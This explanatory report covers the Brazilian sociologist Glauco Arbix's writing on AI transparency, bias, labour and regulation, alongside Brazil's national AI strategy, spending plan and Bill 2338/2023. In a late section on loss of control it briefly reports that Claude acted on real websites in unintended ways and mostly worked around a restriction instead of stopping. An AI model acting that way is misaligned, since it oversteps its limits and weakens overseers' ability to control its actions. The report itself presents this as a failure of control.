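# Glauco Arbix on AI, innovation policy and Brazil's national AI strategy

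## Who is Glauco Arbix, and which Brazilian policies does he write about?

Glauco Arbix is a Brazilian sociologist, a full professor at the University of São Paulo (USP) and a former head of two federal bodies central to Brazil's research and innovation policy. In recent years he has written about artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that AI systems must be transparent and subject to public rules, and that Brazil must learn to build them instead of only using what others make.

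His first posts were academic. His entry in the BrCris research directory, *Glauco Antonio Truzzi Arbix*, lists teaching at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in São Paulo in 1995 and in the political science department of the University of Campinas (Unicamp) in 1996 and 1997, then postdoctoral stays at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1999 and the London School of Economics in 2002. From 2003 to 2006 he was president of Ipea, the federal institute for applied economic research, and coordinated the Núcleo de Assuntos Estratégicos (NAE), a strategic unit advising the president of Brazil. He then sat on an advisory group to the United Nations Development Programme until 2009, and joined Brazil's national science and technology council in 2007. From 2011 to 2015 he was president of Finep, the federal agency for financing innovation. He led Ipea under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva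 and Finep under President Dilma Rousseff, both of the Workers' Party.

He has since returned to university work. *Glauco Antonio Truzzi Arbix*, a page from the São Paulo state research foundation (Fapesp) with data from July 2025, lists three current roles at USP: professor of sociology, head of the Observatory for Innovation at the Institute of Advanced Studies, and head of the humanities area at the Center for Artificial Intelligence.

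Arbix's years in government influenced how he writes about AI. In *Potencial e riscos da IA na ciência*, Arbix (2024) calls AI the most powerful technology that humanity has created, and too important for a handful of giant corporations to control almost alone. He looks first to the state for a remedy, rather than to consumers, courts or the profession. He writes that public authorities everywhere have an obligation to set limits and safeguards on AI research and development as well as use.

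A later text, *Uma IA responsável não emergirá de forma automática* (Pacheco, Freire and Arbix, 2025), reflects the habits of an innovation agency more clearly. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads across the whole economy and generates further inventions, as electricity did. It describes a global race for talent and investment, and sees in it a chance for countries like Brazil to improve their position in the world. People who finance innovation tend to think about new technologies this way, as opportunities for latecomers that last only a limited time and require a country to act before they pass.

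### The Center for Artificial Intelligence

Arbix took up the subject of AI at the Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI). USP won a joint call for proposals that Fapesp and IBM issued in 2019, and the centre opened in 2020. Fapesp's *Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI)* describes an "Engineering Research Center" led by the computer scientist Fabio Cozman, with its headquarters on USP's São Paulo campus, sites in three other cities, and three partner institutions outside USP. Most of its work is technical, including language tools for Portuguese and Brazil's Indigenous languages, machine learning for climate and ocean prediction, and conversational agents. One result Fapesp highlights is a system that makes weather forecasts, including those for shipping, 20% more accurate. The centre has been testing it at the port of Santos.

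Arbix's work falls under the fourth line of research, which assesses the state of AI and its impact on society. He and his USP colleague João Paulo Veiga led the group responsible for it, called "AI Humanity". The Center for Artificial Intelligence's *AI Humanity* lists 16 members. Several came from Arbix's own faculty of philosophy, letters and human sciences, and others from USP's engineering, law and communications schools, the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, and Cebrap, a São Paulo social research institute. The technical and social sides worked closely together, as in *Inteligência Artificial*, an open-access volume from USP's Institute of Advanced Studies in which Cozman, Plonski and Neri brought Arbix together with computer scientists and other scholars. Cozman runs the centre, and Guilherme Ary Plonski belonged to Arbix's group.

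A public foundation and a private company fund the centre. Brandão (2024), in *Mapeamento dos centros de Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, puts its funding at R$4 million a year, not counting USP's contribution. Under this Fapesp programme, the company is also expected to help choose the research topics, take an active part in the work and use the results. This is relevant to Arbix's warnings about corporate control of AI, because one of the world's large technology companies co-financed the centre where he worked. The funding does not make his warnings wrong, and he directs them at the whole industry.

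It is less clear whether the centre still receives this funding. Fapesp gives the grant's term as August 2020 to July 2025. Brandão's total of about R$240 million for C4AI and ten sister centres counts ten years of funding for each, so a second five-year period was evidently expected at the start. The humanities post in Arbix's career summary dates from the last month of the first period, so it is weaker evidence for what he does at the centre now.

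The sums are modest for a country that wants to catch up. Brandão compares them with the €225 million France allotted to four comparable centres for 2019–2023. He also counts 2,202 scientific documents on AI by Brazilian researchers in 2014–2018 and 3,367 in 2019–2023. Brazil still fell from 13th to 17th place in the world because other countries' output grew faster. USP produced the most in Brazil, with 479 documents in the later period, followed by Unicamp with 195. Brazil had 17 papers at AAAI, one of the main AI conferences, over those five years, while China had 1,994.

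### Three policies: a strategy, a plan and a bill

The Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial (EBIA) is Brazil's national AI strategy, which the science ministry issued by ordinance on 6 April 2021, under President Jair Bolsonaro. It contains 73 "strategic actions" under nine headings. Three headings cut across all sectors: law and ethical use (12 actions), governance (15) and international matters (4). The other six cover digital education, workforce training, research and entrepreneurship, use in industry, use in government, and public security. The body in charge of carrying out the strategy later narrowed it considerably and, Brandão reports, gave priority to only one of the 15 governance actions, the creation of a Brazilian AI observatory. The ministry began revising the whole strategy in December 2023 and meant to finish by May 2024, but Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho*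 (2025), a December 2025 evaluation of national AI policy, still identifies EBIA by the 2021 ordinance. The evaluation credits the strategy with a broad diagnosis of the country's problems but finds no consolidated set of baseline indicators, without which nobody can measure how much the 73 actions have changed.

The Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA) is the spending plan that is supposed to turn the strategy into projects. It covers 2024 to 2028, under Lula's third government, and the science ministry coordinates it. Its five lines are infrastructure and development, training, better public services, innovation in companies, and support for regulation and governance. Its estimated total is about R$23 billion, nearly a hundred times the ten-year total for the 11 research centres. That comparison somewhat overstates the plan's size, because the estimate combines budget money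 with contributions from companies and partner institutions and with public and private credit, which firms must repay, unlike grants. The plan's promises include high-performance computing, research funding and stronger applied research centres. In December 2026 it is in the third of its five years. A year earlier, the Senado Federal warned that its success would depend on whether the state could turn guidelines into measurable and transparent results.

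Bill 2338/2023, Brazil's general AI bill, sorts systems by the risk they pose to people and their rights, as the news site Brasil de Fato explained on the day of the Senate vote. Low-risk tools, which would probably include translators and virtual assistants, need only follow the general rules on data protection and fundamental rights. High-risk uses require an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the harm a system could do. These uses include autonomous vehicles, health, education and the selection of candidates for public jobs or university places. The bill bans systems of "excessive risk", including autonomous weapons and techniques that influence people subliminally, and allows live facial recognition in public spaces only in specific situations. The category depends on context, so the same face-recognition software may count as low-risk when it unlocks a phone and high-risk when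 police use it to watch a crowd. A new national system of regulation and governance, supervised by the data protection authority (ANPD), would enforce the rules.

The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. The official record in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) lists four senators as opposed: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The newspaper Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) later called the vote unanimous, which this record contradicts. The Senate approved a substitute for Senator Rodrigo Pacheco's original text, and seven other AI bills, the oldest from 2019, were archived as a result. The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025.

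The bill then slowed down in the Chamber of Deputies. It went to a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, the deputy who drafts the report on which the others vote. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled public hearings first, then the report, then debate and a decision in committee. The hearings took place on time, and the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 between 20 May and 30 September 2025, but the report took longer. By May 2026 the government had added a complementary bill to create the regulatory system. In June, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026), Ribeiro was still writing the report, and the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, refused to call a vote without an understanding with the Senate. He had a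 practical reason to want one, since the bill would go back to the Senate if the Chamber amended it.

Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that the vote on the AI bill would wait until after the elections, which left companies without a general law while the electoral court's strict demands applied at once. On 1 October, the bill was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It was still there on 5 November, after the presidential runoff, when Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) examined its requirement that AI developers pay copyright holders. Almost two years after the Senate vote, Brazil had a strategy and a spending plan for AI but no general law.

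### His writings on AI

Arbix wrote about AI throughout this period, in different kinds of texts. The earliest of his main texts on the subject is a 2020 journal article on transparency, published before the government issued EBIA. His scholarly writing on AI also includes a contribution to the USP volume that Cozman co-edited.

In 2024 he organised a dossier, a themed set of articles, on AI in scientific research for issue 141 of the university's journal *Revista USP*. The issue covered April to June and appeared months before the Senate vote. He was the sole author of an eight-page article in it on the potential and risks of AI in science, so its claims about corporate power and the duties of the state can be attributed to him. The other articles show which topics he thought worth discussing, but he didn't write them, so their arguments can't be attributed to him.

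Arbix's article with Carlos Américo Pacheco and Alexandre Freire is dated 2 December 2025, when the bill was already waiting in the Chamber. It is a short opinion piece about "responsible AI". Arbix endorsed its views on Brazil's opportunity by signing it, but we can't tell from a joint text which of the three first proposed them.

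## Why does he put transparency first, and what rules does he want?

In *A transparência no centro da construção de uma IA ética*, Arbix (2020) bases his case on the fact that nobody can fully trace how the most successful AI systems reach their results, not even the people who made them. The journal *Novos Estudos* published the article and gives its English title as *Transparency at the Heart of Building an Ethical AI*. Arbix writes as a sociologist and admits the limits of his technical knowledge. He promises to treat AI neither as a new Frankenstein nor as just another technology, because it raises ethical problems for which nobody has a ready solution.

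### The black box

The systems that worry Arbix use deep learning, which relies on neural networks. A neural network is a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, the network processes examples and the strengths are adjusted repeatedly to improve its results. Arbix gives the example of a system that learns to recognise dogs. Its developers supply thousands of photographs and a powerful computer, but no rule for what a dog looks like. The network forms its own rule, spread across all its connections, and applies it to new photographs.

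New data can also change the categories the designers started with, he writes, whether humans label the examples beforehand or leave the algorithm to find the groupings itself. In both cases the algorithm sets the rules for handling new inputs without the operator taking part, which is why such systems are commonly called "black boxes".

Arbix calls some AI methods, such as decision trees, much more transparent and traceable than neural networks. A decision tree is a series of questions that a person can read from top to bottom. So a system's opacity depends on the technique people choose for it.

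He worries about opacity mainly because it hides bias. A wrong result may come from the designer's values, distorted data, a flaw in the system's architecture or ambiguous regulation, and an outsider who sees only the result can't tell which. He points to San Francisco, which in 2019 became the first US city to ban the public sector from using facial recognition, after errors that affected women, Black people and the poor most. He also mentions Black US senators whom the city's system supposedly identified as criminals, but he gives no source for that case, so it is weak evidence.

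Better evidence comes from Brazil. Pesquisa FAPESP (2023) reported an analysis by researchers at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte, who used data from a network that monitors public security in eight states. Of the 151 people police detained in 2019 using facial recognition cameras, 90% were Black. The figure doesn't show how often the software was wrong. Police may have put the cameras in certain neighbourhoods, or the list of wanted people may already have been skewed. Without access to the system and its data, outsiders can't tell these explanations apart, which is the problem that concerns Arbix.

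Arbix thinks designers become more responsible for their systems as those systems become more autonomous, though some researchers had argued the opposite. He says autonomous systems are hard to predict in ethical terms because their makers didn't design them for moral reasoning or didn't fit the systems' values to those of the society that uses them. He adds that society expects makers to take this responsibility before it will trust the technology. The argument works best as a claim about who should answer for harm. A company that can't follow its own system's reasoning could hardly have foreseen each error, but it chose to deploy the system.

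He therefore wants ethical rules to apply first to people and institutions, including developers, manufacturers, users and public managers. He writes that machines can be called trustworthy only as a metaphor, since only humans are trustworthy, "or are not". The title of his 2021 chapter in a volume edited by Cozman and colleagues states more bluntly that algorithms are not intelligent and have no ethics, "we do".

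### What happens to a loan application

Arbix uses an app that grants or refuses credit to show how human choices get into an algorithm. Before using any data, the programmers have to decide what "creditworthy" means, a notion he calls slippery. A lender might apply it to anyone likely to repay on time, or to the customers who bring in the most profit, some of whom pay late and owe extra interest. The same applicants would rank differently under these two definitions, and the programmers couldn't tell from data which one is right.

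Arbix's other criteria are the profit margin the lender expects, the rate of risk it will accept, the number of instalments that makes economic sense, and personal data such as age, income, gender and schooling. If lenders used to refuse women more often than men in the same financial position, an algorithm that learns from their records can repeat that discrimination, even though nobody wrote a rule about women. Arbix also refers to research in which the learning process amplified the bias in the data.

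Ordinary testing may not catch this. He quotes a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas and others, who warn that standard validation uses data from the same sample as the training, so the test has the same flaws as the model. Even a sample that mirrors the population doesn't guarantee that a model works equally well for everyone. Suppose that nine in ten applicants belong to one group and the model classifies 95% of them correctly, but only 70% of the remaining tenth. Its overall accuracy of 92.5% looks respectable but doesn't show how much less accurate it is for the smaller group.

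Arbix wants two safeguards against this. Explainability means someone can trace the algorithm's path to a result, from its design to its final use. In the credit case, the lender could tell a rejected applicant how it defined creditworthiness, which criteria it applied and which ones led to the refusal. Auditability means users or public authorities can review, test and, where necessary, correct the algorithm's decisions. For instance, an inspector could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and compare the answers.

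That kind of test doesn't require anyone to see inside the system, so a regulator can to some extent audit a system that nobody can explain. Arbix presents explainability and auditability together and pays little attention to the difference, even though it would help him answer the main objection to his argument.

### Does accuracy make up for opacity?

The objection is that a system that is right more often than the people it replaces may be worth using even if nobody can explain it. Judges, doctors and loan officers are biased and confused too, and they don't always know why they decided as they did. Arbix refers readers to Elizabeth Holm's 2019 defense of black boxes in *Science* for a fuller treatment.

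He concedes a good deal to this view. He accepts that a comparison of human and machine errors may favour the machine in several fields. He also accepts that the complexity that makes deep learning accurate prevents users and creators from seeing how it works, so strictly requiring transparency could reduce accuracy. He calls this a flagrant dilemma. He doesn't ask anyone to give up neural networks, and he reports that many computer scientists regard work on transparency as a complement to them.

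His answer is to treat sensitive fields differently. In health care he considers human supervision practically mandatory, and says that even then "the doubt is suffocating". Doctors and patients hesitate to accept an algorithm's advice when they don't know its criteria, especially if the treatment is invasive or risky. More generally, he expects algorithms with a large social impact to lose credibility if their makers can't clearly explain how they work.

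This solves only part of the problem. A doctor who supervises an opaque system can accept or overrule its recommendation but can't check the reasoning behind it. The patient gains someone answerable for the decision, which Arbix would value, but the system remains opaque. His prediction about trust is also open to doubt. *Atuação parlamentar e a Teoria da Regulação Responsiva na Regulação da IA* (Dalmoro, 2025) cites a survey that ranked Brazilians fourth among the nationalities most inclined to trust AI, at 56%, behind India, China and South Africa. One survey can't show whether trust is rising or falling, but opacity had evidently not destroyed it.

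Juliano Maranhão, Juliana Abrusio and Marco Almada give a better reply in the chapter that follows his in the Cozman volume. They point out that a legal decision needs a justification in terms of norms, and that the statistical correlations behind machine learning have limited explanatory power. They want legal AI to combine machine learning with explicit models of legal knowledge. Even if the machine makes no mistakes, their argument applies wherever an institution owes people a reason as well as a correct answer, and that surely includes a prisoner whose release depends on a risk score.

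Arbix asks whether the accuracy of these systems will be enough to compensate for their lack of transparency, but he doesn't answer. In a footnote he lists tools from Google and Microsoft for explaining machine-learning models, but says the problems persist. He suggests at the end that if researchers can't make present systems transparent, they should look for ways to move beyond them, however advanced they are. In 2024, after ChatGPT had changed the field, he still listed the difficulty of explaining scientific results among the ethical questions a national AI system would have to deal with.

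### From ethics codes to law

By 2020 companies and international bodies had produced many codes of AI ethics. Arbix sees an emerging consensus in them on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. He doesn't think these principles are enough. Most of the codes have no enforcement mechanism, and they don't always identify the real problem. The principles are also hard to apply, because people disagree about what a word like "fairness" requires. He considers that disagreement healthy and warns that it is naive or arrogant to believe programmers can simplify an ethical principle and fix it in an algorithm.

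He argues for law partly because legislation comes with checks and balances and some democratic participation. Without public attention, developers, scientists and corporations may settle the ethics of AI among themselves. In 2020 he already saw a "great oligopoly" in which a few companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, controlled the huge databases that advanced research depends on and directly influenced the drafting of regulation.

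He also wants companies and universities to expand their expert committees and give them the authority to monitor, assess and even stop projects that depart from the institution's publicly stated ethics. He thinks people who work on AI, from developers to policy makers, should be trained in its social consequences and assessed on that training.

For public policy he turns to the Toronto Declaration, a 2018 text on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. He draws four proposals from it:

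- create formal and informal forums, national and state, where governments, companies, academics and civil society design the governance of AI;
- record, document and debate good ethical practice;
- advance the discussion of procedures for reducing ethical risks in the production of AI systems;
- encourage ethical training for new generations of AI researchers, at every level of education.

Arbix's four proposals are sensible but surprisingly mild. He has just complained that ethics codes lack enforcement, yet none of the proposals includes any. They provide for discussion, documentation and training, and leave the future forums to decide who may inspect an algorithm or what happens to a company that refuses.

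The 2021 chapter doesn't fill this gap. It is nearly the same text as the article, though Arbix calls more firmly for law. He promises pointers towards a "legal-regulatory framework", where in the article he wrote more loosely about protecting society, and he drops the qualifier "in most cases" from his claim that codes have no enforcement mechanisms. But the chapter doesn't include the Toronto proposals, so it has even less detail about what the law should require.

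The most concrete legal right in the article is the right to ask about the logic behind an algorithm's decisions. Arbix explains that the European Union's data protection regulation established this right and that article 20 of Brazil's data protection law already reflected it. The rejected loan applicant could use it to learn which criteria the lender applied. But if the algorithm is a black box, the lender couldn't explain how it reached the decision, because the lender wouldn't know either.

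Four years later, in 2024, Arbix took a harsher tone. He wrote that the few companies that dominate large language models live in a "simulacrum" of self-regulation, an imitation with no real effect. In his view, this prolongs the policy that has governed digital technology since the 1970s and led to the loss of control and mass disinformation that societies now suffer. He adds that the big conglomerates constrain governments and hold back national and global rules. He wants the state to act early to protect society, instead of "chasing the accomplished fact", and to set limits without stifling creativity and innovation.

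Arbix cites a 26-fold rise in AI incidents and controversies between 2012 and 2021, reported by Stanford University's AI Index. The rise alone doesn't show that the technology became more dangerous or that self-regulation failed, because people also used AI far more by 2021 and probably reported its failures more often.

His claim about corporate pressure has firmer support in Brazil. In the weeks before the Senate voted on Bill 2338/2023, Brasil de Fato named Google, Meta and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) among those resisting it. When a Senate committee tried and failed to vote on the rapporteur's report, the outlet blamed lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and resistance from the right and far right. Brasil de Fato is left-wing and favours regulation, but Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça* also describes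 delays caused by disputes with business and the big technology companies. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, then changed provisions that raised costs for business, and he focused the governance duties on high-risk systems.

### What he says about the bill

Much of Arbix's vocabulary appears in the original text of the bill, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023). Its principles include transparency, explainability, intelligibility and auditability. They also include the traceability of decisions throughout a system's life, so that a particular person or company can be held responsible. This is close to his view that humans must answer for what machines do. These terms were already common in the international literature he cites, so the overlap isn't evidence that he influenced the drafting. The Senate later passed a substitute text.

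He returned to the subject in the December 2025 opinion piece with Carlos Américo Pacheco, a former executive secretary of the science ministry, and Alexandre Freire, a senior engineering director at Google. In their only sentence on the bill, they describe it as an attempt to regulate AI through the governance of risks and say that the debate on how best to legislate is well under way. They neither endorse the bill nor ask for changes. They then write that Brazil can go further, with a new mentality of cooperation and experiment. Their example is regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under supervision and adapted rules.

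A sandbox could serve the aims of the 2020 article quite well. A lender might test its credit algorithm there while a public authority submitted trial applications and required corrections before launch. But that depends on who supervises the sandbox and what they are allowed to see, which the three authors don't discuss. Unless an inspector had real powers, a sandbox would be hard to distinguish from the self-regulation that Arbix attacked in 2024.

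The piece also departs from what Arbix wrote in 2020, when he placed responsibility squarely on the creators of autonomous systems. In 2025 he and his co-authors call responsibility for developing AI "collective" and leave out corporate control. The occasion probably explains some of this, since they were announcing a university chair that Google had helped to create. The difference isn't enough to conclude that Arbix had changed his mind. But Google had resisted the bill a year before, and one of its directors signed the piece with him, so it is a poor guide to how strict he thinks the law should be.

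Almost everyone in the debate shares his stated aim of balancing control with the encouragement of innovation, but they disagree about where the balance lies. The Rio de Janeiro technology institute ITS Rio (2024) wanted lawmakers to rebuild a substitute version of the bill around competitiveness, risks and innovation. Its comments focused on sandboxes, small firms and startups, and research and development. It also asked for a broader public consultation, like those Brazil had held for its internet and data protection laws. Business groups stated the fear behind such requests more directly, warning of "excessive regulation".

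Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025), who defend the bill, reject the idea that regulation kills innovation and say its purpose is to promote responsible innovation. Arbix's 2024 article fits this position well. In 2025 he emphasizes experiment, which is closer to ITS Rio's position, but he does not criticize the bill as too strict.

Digital rights groups pressed in the other direction. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) calls for an "active responsibility" that puts transparency and diversity into practice from the design stage onwards. Otherwise, the coalition warns, Brazil would be endorsing structural discrimination and racist and colonial perspectives. This is very close to Arbix's credit example, in which the harm begins when programmers choose their definitions. The Senate's version didn't satisfy everyone on this side either. An interviewee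 in Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), concerned about digital artists losing work to AI, said that it guaranteed the minimum for safe use and that the Chamber should take up further amendments.

According to the same report, the bill's new governance system would include self-regulation bodies alongside state agencies and experts, which fits poorly with Arbix's views. Whether these bodies would be another "simulacrum" depends on the powers of the public authority above them. Theorists of responsive regulation, a school that began with Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, accept self-regulation provided that the state can impose tougher measures when companies don't cooperate. Dalmoro compared four versions of the bill, from the original to the one the Senate passed, using software that analyses how often words occur and how they are connected. He concluded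 that the senators had moved the text away from responsive regulation. Word patterns are an indirect measure of how a law would work, and a regulator could still use its powers responsively. But if he is right, the Senate's changes made the bill less suited to the mixture of cooperation and public control that Arbix seems to want.

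## What does he expect AI to do to work, science and universities?

In 2020 Arbix thought of AI as a set of narrow tools for finding patterns. He distinguished "narrow" AI, which performs particular tasks such as translating, composing music or diagnosing certain diseases, from "strong" AI, which would have human-like intelligence. In his view, every system in use was narrow, and humanity was "very far" from strong AI. Existing systems did some tasks very well but were weak compared with a person, and they barely coped with emotion, thought or self-awareness. A system that recognised a dog, he wrote, was carrying out a sophisticated statistical operation rather than reasoning.

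He later described AI in grander terms. In 2024 he called it the most powerful technology humanity has created. In December 2025, at the launch of the university chair that Google had helped create, he said that for the first time in history a technology could drastically reduce the cost of cognition (Arbix, 2025, *De olho no futuro*). He added that AI replaces more than muscle and enters areas that people considered a human monopoly until recently.

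These statements conflict less than they seem to. In 2020 he already compared AI with electricity and the steam engine, and thought it might do more for economic growth than other technologies. "Narrow" described how the machines worked, not what they might do to an economy. His view of what machines can't do did change. In January 2020 Arbix (2020) told readers of the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* that machines lacked judgement, creativity and emotional intelligence, and couldn't negotiate or manage people, but the 2025 speech contains no such list.

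His claim about the cost of cognition is imprecise, because calculation is a form of cognition and computers made it cheap decades ago. The range of mental work that a single system can do is new.

His 2020 estimate of the distance to strong AI has not held up well. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Such a system may have no emotions or self-awareness, but "pattern-finding"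 is no longer a useful description of what it can do. Current models are still uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

### Apocalypse and determinism

Arbix dismisses fears of machines taking over. In the January 2020 newspaper article, he wrote that the end of humanity and absolute control by machines, as in the *Terminator* films, were useful only as a measure of what was not happening. In 2025 he said that he and his colleagues were neither dazzled by the technology nor "neo-Luddites" who saw an apocalypse coming.

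He also rejects technological determinism, the belief that a technology's own logic determines what happens to society. In 2020 he wrote that technologies are social artefacts, made by people under political and economic pressure. In the 2025 speech he said that the course of AI is in dispute and that each of its possible paths would affect people's lives differently, especially those of the most vulnerable.

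Arbix argues very little about loss of control. In his 2020 journal article, he mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who works with the hypothesis that advanced systems could write their own code, surpass human intelligence and threaten human existence. Arbix called such research "more than controversial" and said that it and its critics deserved fuller treatment elsewhere. He did not provide that treatment in the 2024 article or the 2025 speech. He also quoted a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that machines might go beyond some of their designers' limitations and become both effective and dangerous, which he took mainly as a reminder of programmers' responsibility.

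In 2020 Arbix could set the subject aside because strong AI was so far off, but that reason is much weaker now. His rejection of determinism isn't a substitute, because someone can agree that people choose how to build AI and still fear that they will choose to build something they can't correct. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal. The incidents were small, but they were failures of control, which Arbix's usual subjects of bias, jobs and disinformation don't cover.

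### Jobs, skills and inequality

In 2018, well before ChatGPT, Arbix presented a study of how new technologies affect employment, skills and income. About 40 people had worked on it for Brazil's industry ministry and industrial development agency. Julião, a reporter for Fapesp's news agency, cited one forecast that a billion jobs would be lost worldwide by 2022, and another, from the International Federation of Robotics, that no jobs would be lost and at least 1.9 million would be created by 2021. Arbix said the real impact was very hard to measure, and he has been cautious about totals ever since.

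He prefers to explain how jobs change. In the January 2020 article he wrote that new technologies affect tasks as well as whole jobs. Suppose software takes over half of what four bank clerks do. The bank could keep two of them, or it could keep all four and serve more customers, so the effect on employment depends partly on the employer.

Arbix developed this point when Noujaim, Kipnis and Penz interviewed him for *Cadernos Vale a Pena Perguntar* (2023), a collection of conversations about the future of work. He said a company can buy a machine designed to replace people or one designed to work with them. By his account, a BMW factory in South Carolina dropped a plan for full robotisation because it wanted to combine human and robot skills. He thinks this kind of hybrid work is the most likely future. But one luxury carmaker is weak evidence for that, because a business with lower margins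 may decide differently.

Álvaro Comin, a USP sociologist and fellow researcher at C4AI, says in the same collection that Europe and the United States develop labour-saving technologies because their populations are ageing and workers are scarce. He says Brazil then imports these technologies, although its problem is finding better work for a large labour force. This weakens the argument from choice, because Brazilian employers are choosing among machines that others designed for different conditions. It also supports Arbix's wish for Brazil to build AI as well as use it.

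His account of inequality draws on the economist David Autor. He describes the workforce as a pyramid, with the least qualified at the bottom and judges, psychiatrists and executives at the top. Automation used to replace routine work, but AI now reaches the middle of the pyramid, and the new jobs it creates tend to require skills that most displaced workers don't have. Bank tellers and bus conductors won't all become programmers. He fears a country divided into 20% on one side and 80% on the other, though these figures are illustrative.

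He also wrote, in 2020, that according to "studies", 70% of children then in preschool would work in occupations that didn't yet exist. He didn't name the studies, and nobody can check the forecast until those children grow up.

His claims about current work in Brazil were less speculative. He observed that apps were breaking jobs into projects and turning people's own cars, bicycles and rooms into tools for work. He cited research suggesting that this informal work was becoming permanent rather than leading to the regular employment many had hoped for, and that it offered lower pay, little social security and no holidays.

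He also expected digitalisation to be slower and less steady in Brazil than elsewhere. The robot figures he gave in *Quais são os requerimentos e desafios para a inovação na era digital?* fit that prediction. Brazil had just over ten robots per 10,000 employees, against a world average of 113 in 2019 and 868 in South Korea. Generative AI may not follow this pattern, because an office can start using a chatbot without buying machinery. Arbix said in 2023 that intangible technologies spread faster for this reason.

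Blog do IBRE's *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil* estimates that almost 30 million Brazilians, 29.6% of those in work, were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI in the third quarter of 2025. About 5.2 million were in the most exposed group. Exposure was higher among women, young people and the better educated. These figures count people whose work AI could affect, not how many have been harmed. But they support his 2020 claim that lawyers, journalists and managers were no longer safe, and suggest that the top of his 2023 pyramid is less secure than he supposed.

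The effect on inequality is harder to predict. Arbix expects technology to demand more skill and increase inequality. But a literature review by the Consultoria Legislativa da Câmara dos Deputados (2026), which advises Brazil's lower house, concludes that the most qualified workers may be among the hardest hit, because AI reduces the skill some tasks require. Inequality within occupations may therefore fall. Both could happen at once. For example, a chatbot might help a mediocre translator work almost as well as an excellent one, while agencies hire fewer translators of either kind.

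The clearest sign of harm so far is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread job losses. Brazil has far more informal work, so the American figure can't be assumed to apply there. Arbix's pyramid sorts people by qualification and doesn't predict an age gap.

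The gap also matters for his remedies. In 2018 he preferred retraining by employers to a basic income or a tax on robots. By 2023 he had concluded that retraining couldn't reach everyone and that a universal basic income deserved consideration. He still wanted companies, which plan their investments two to four years ahead, to retrain people before the machines arrived, and he suggested a law requiring them to discuss automation plans with workers in advance. These measures protect people who already have a job but do little for graduates whom no company hires.

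His proposals for the state might help such a graduate more. Brazil's government buys a great deal in health, education and transport, and he thinks it could favour systems that share tasks with people. As president of Finep, he asked loan applicants to estimate how many jobs their projects would create. The estimates informed lending decisions, but he never required projects to create jobs, and he doesn't want the state to fix the course of technology in advance. Public buyers could fairly easily ask for the same estimates, although companies have a reason to inflate them.

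### ChatGPT and the university

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Brazilian universities had to decide how to respond. Valeri, writing in USP's newspaper, described academics who wanted researchers to use it as an extra source of information for papers and theses without letting it replace their intellectual work. Arbix thought the university also had "an obligation to study ChatGPT and show its defects and virtues", according to the title of his 21 April 2023 talk in C4AI's *Events History*.

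This position follows from his views that a few companies control the large models and that nobody can fully explain how they work. Society therefore needs competent people outside those companies to examine the models, and universities are an obvious place to find them. In the 2024 article he described critical reflection as decisive for a science that seeks the common good, and he rejected both uncritical enthusiasm for AI and "impotent" criticism.

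He wants universities to change as well. His lecture slides, *Perspectivas para a CT&I no Brasil* (Arbix, 2021), proposed less bureaucracy in research, more interdisciplinary units, and closer links between universities and technical schools. He also wanted computing in the school curriculum from the early years and mass retraining for digital work. In a 2025 speech, he said it would be a mistake for any university to do without AI or play it down. A university that depends on a company's models and money may find it harder to publish the models' defects, and he addressed this only by promising permanent dialogue and mutual respect between USP and Google.

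### AI in scientific research

In his introduction to the 2024 *Revista USP* dossier, his main text on science, Arbix argues that generative AI opens research to more people because easy-to-use tools now do what used to require a programmer's skills. He cites a *Nature* survey of 1,600 scientists, in which about 55% said they benefited from generative AI when editing or translating text. About 40% used AI for programming, but only 15% used it to generate new hypotheses. Help with translation is important for Brazilian researchers who have to publish in English.

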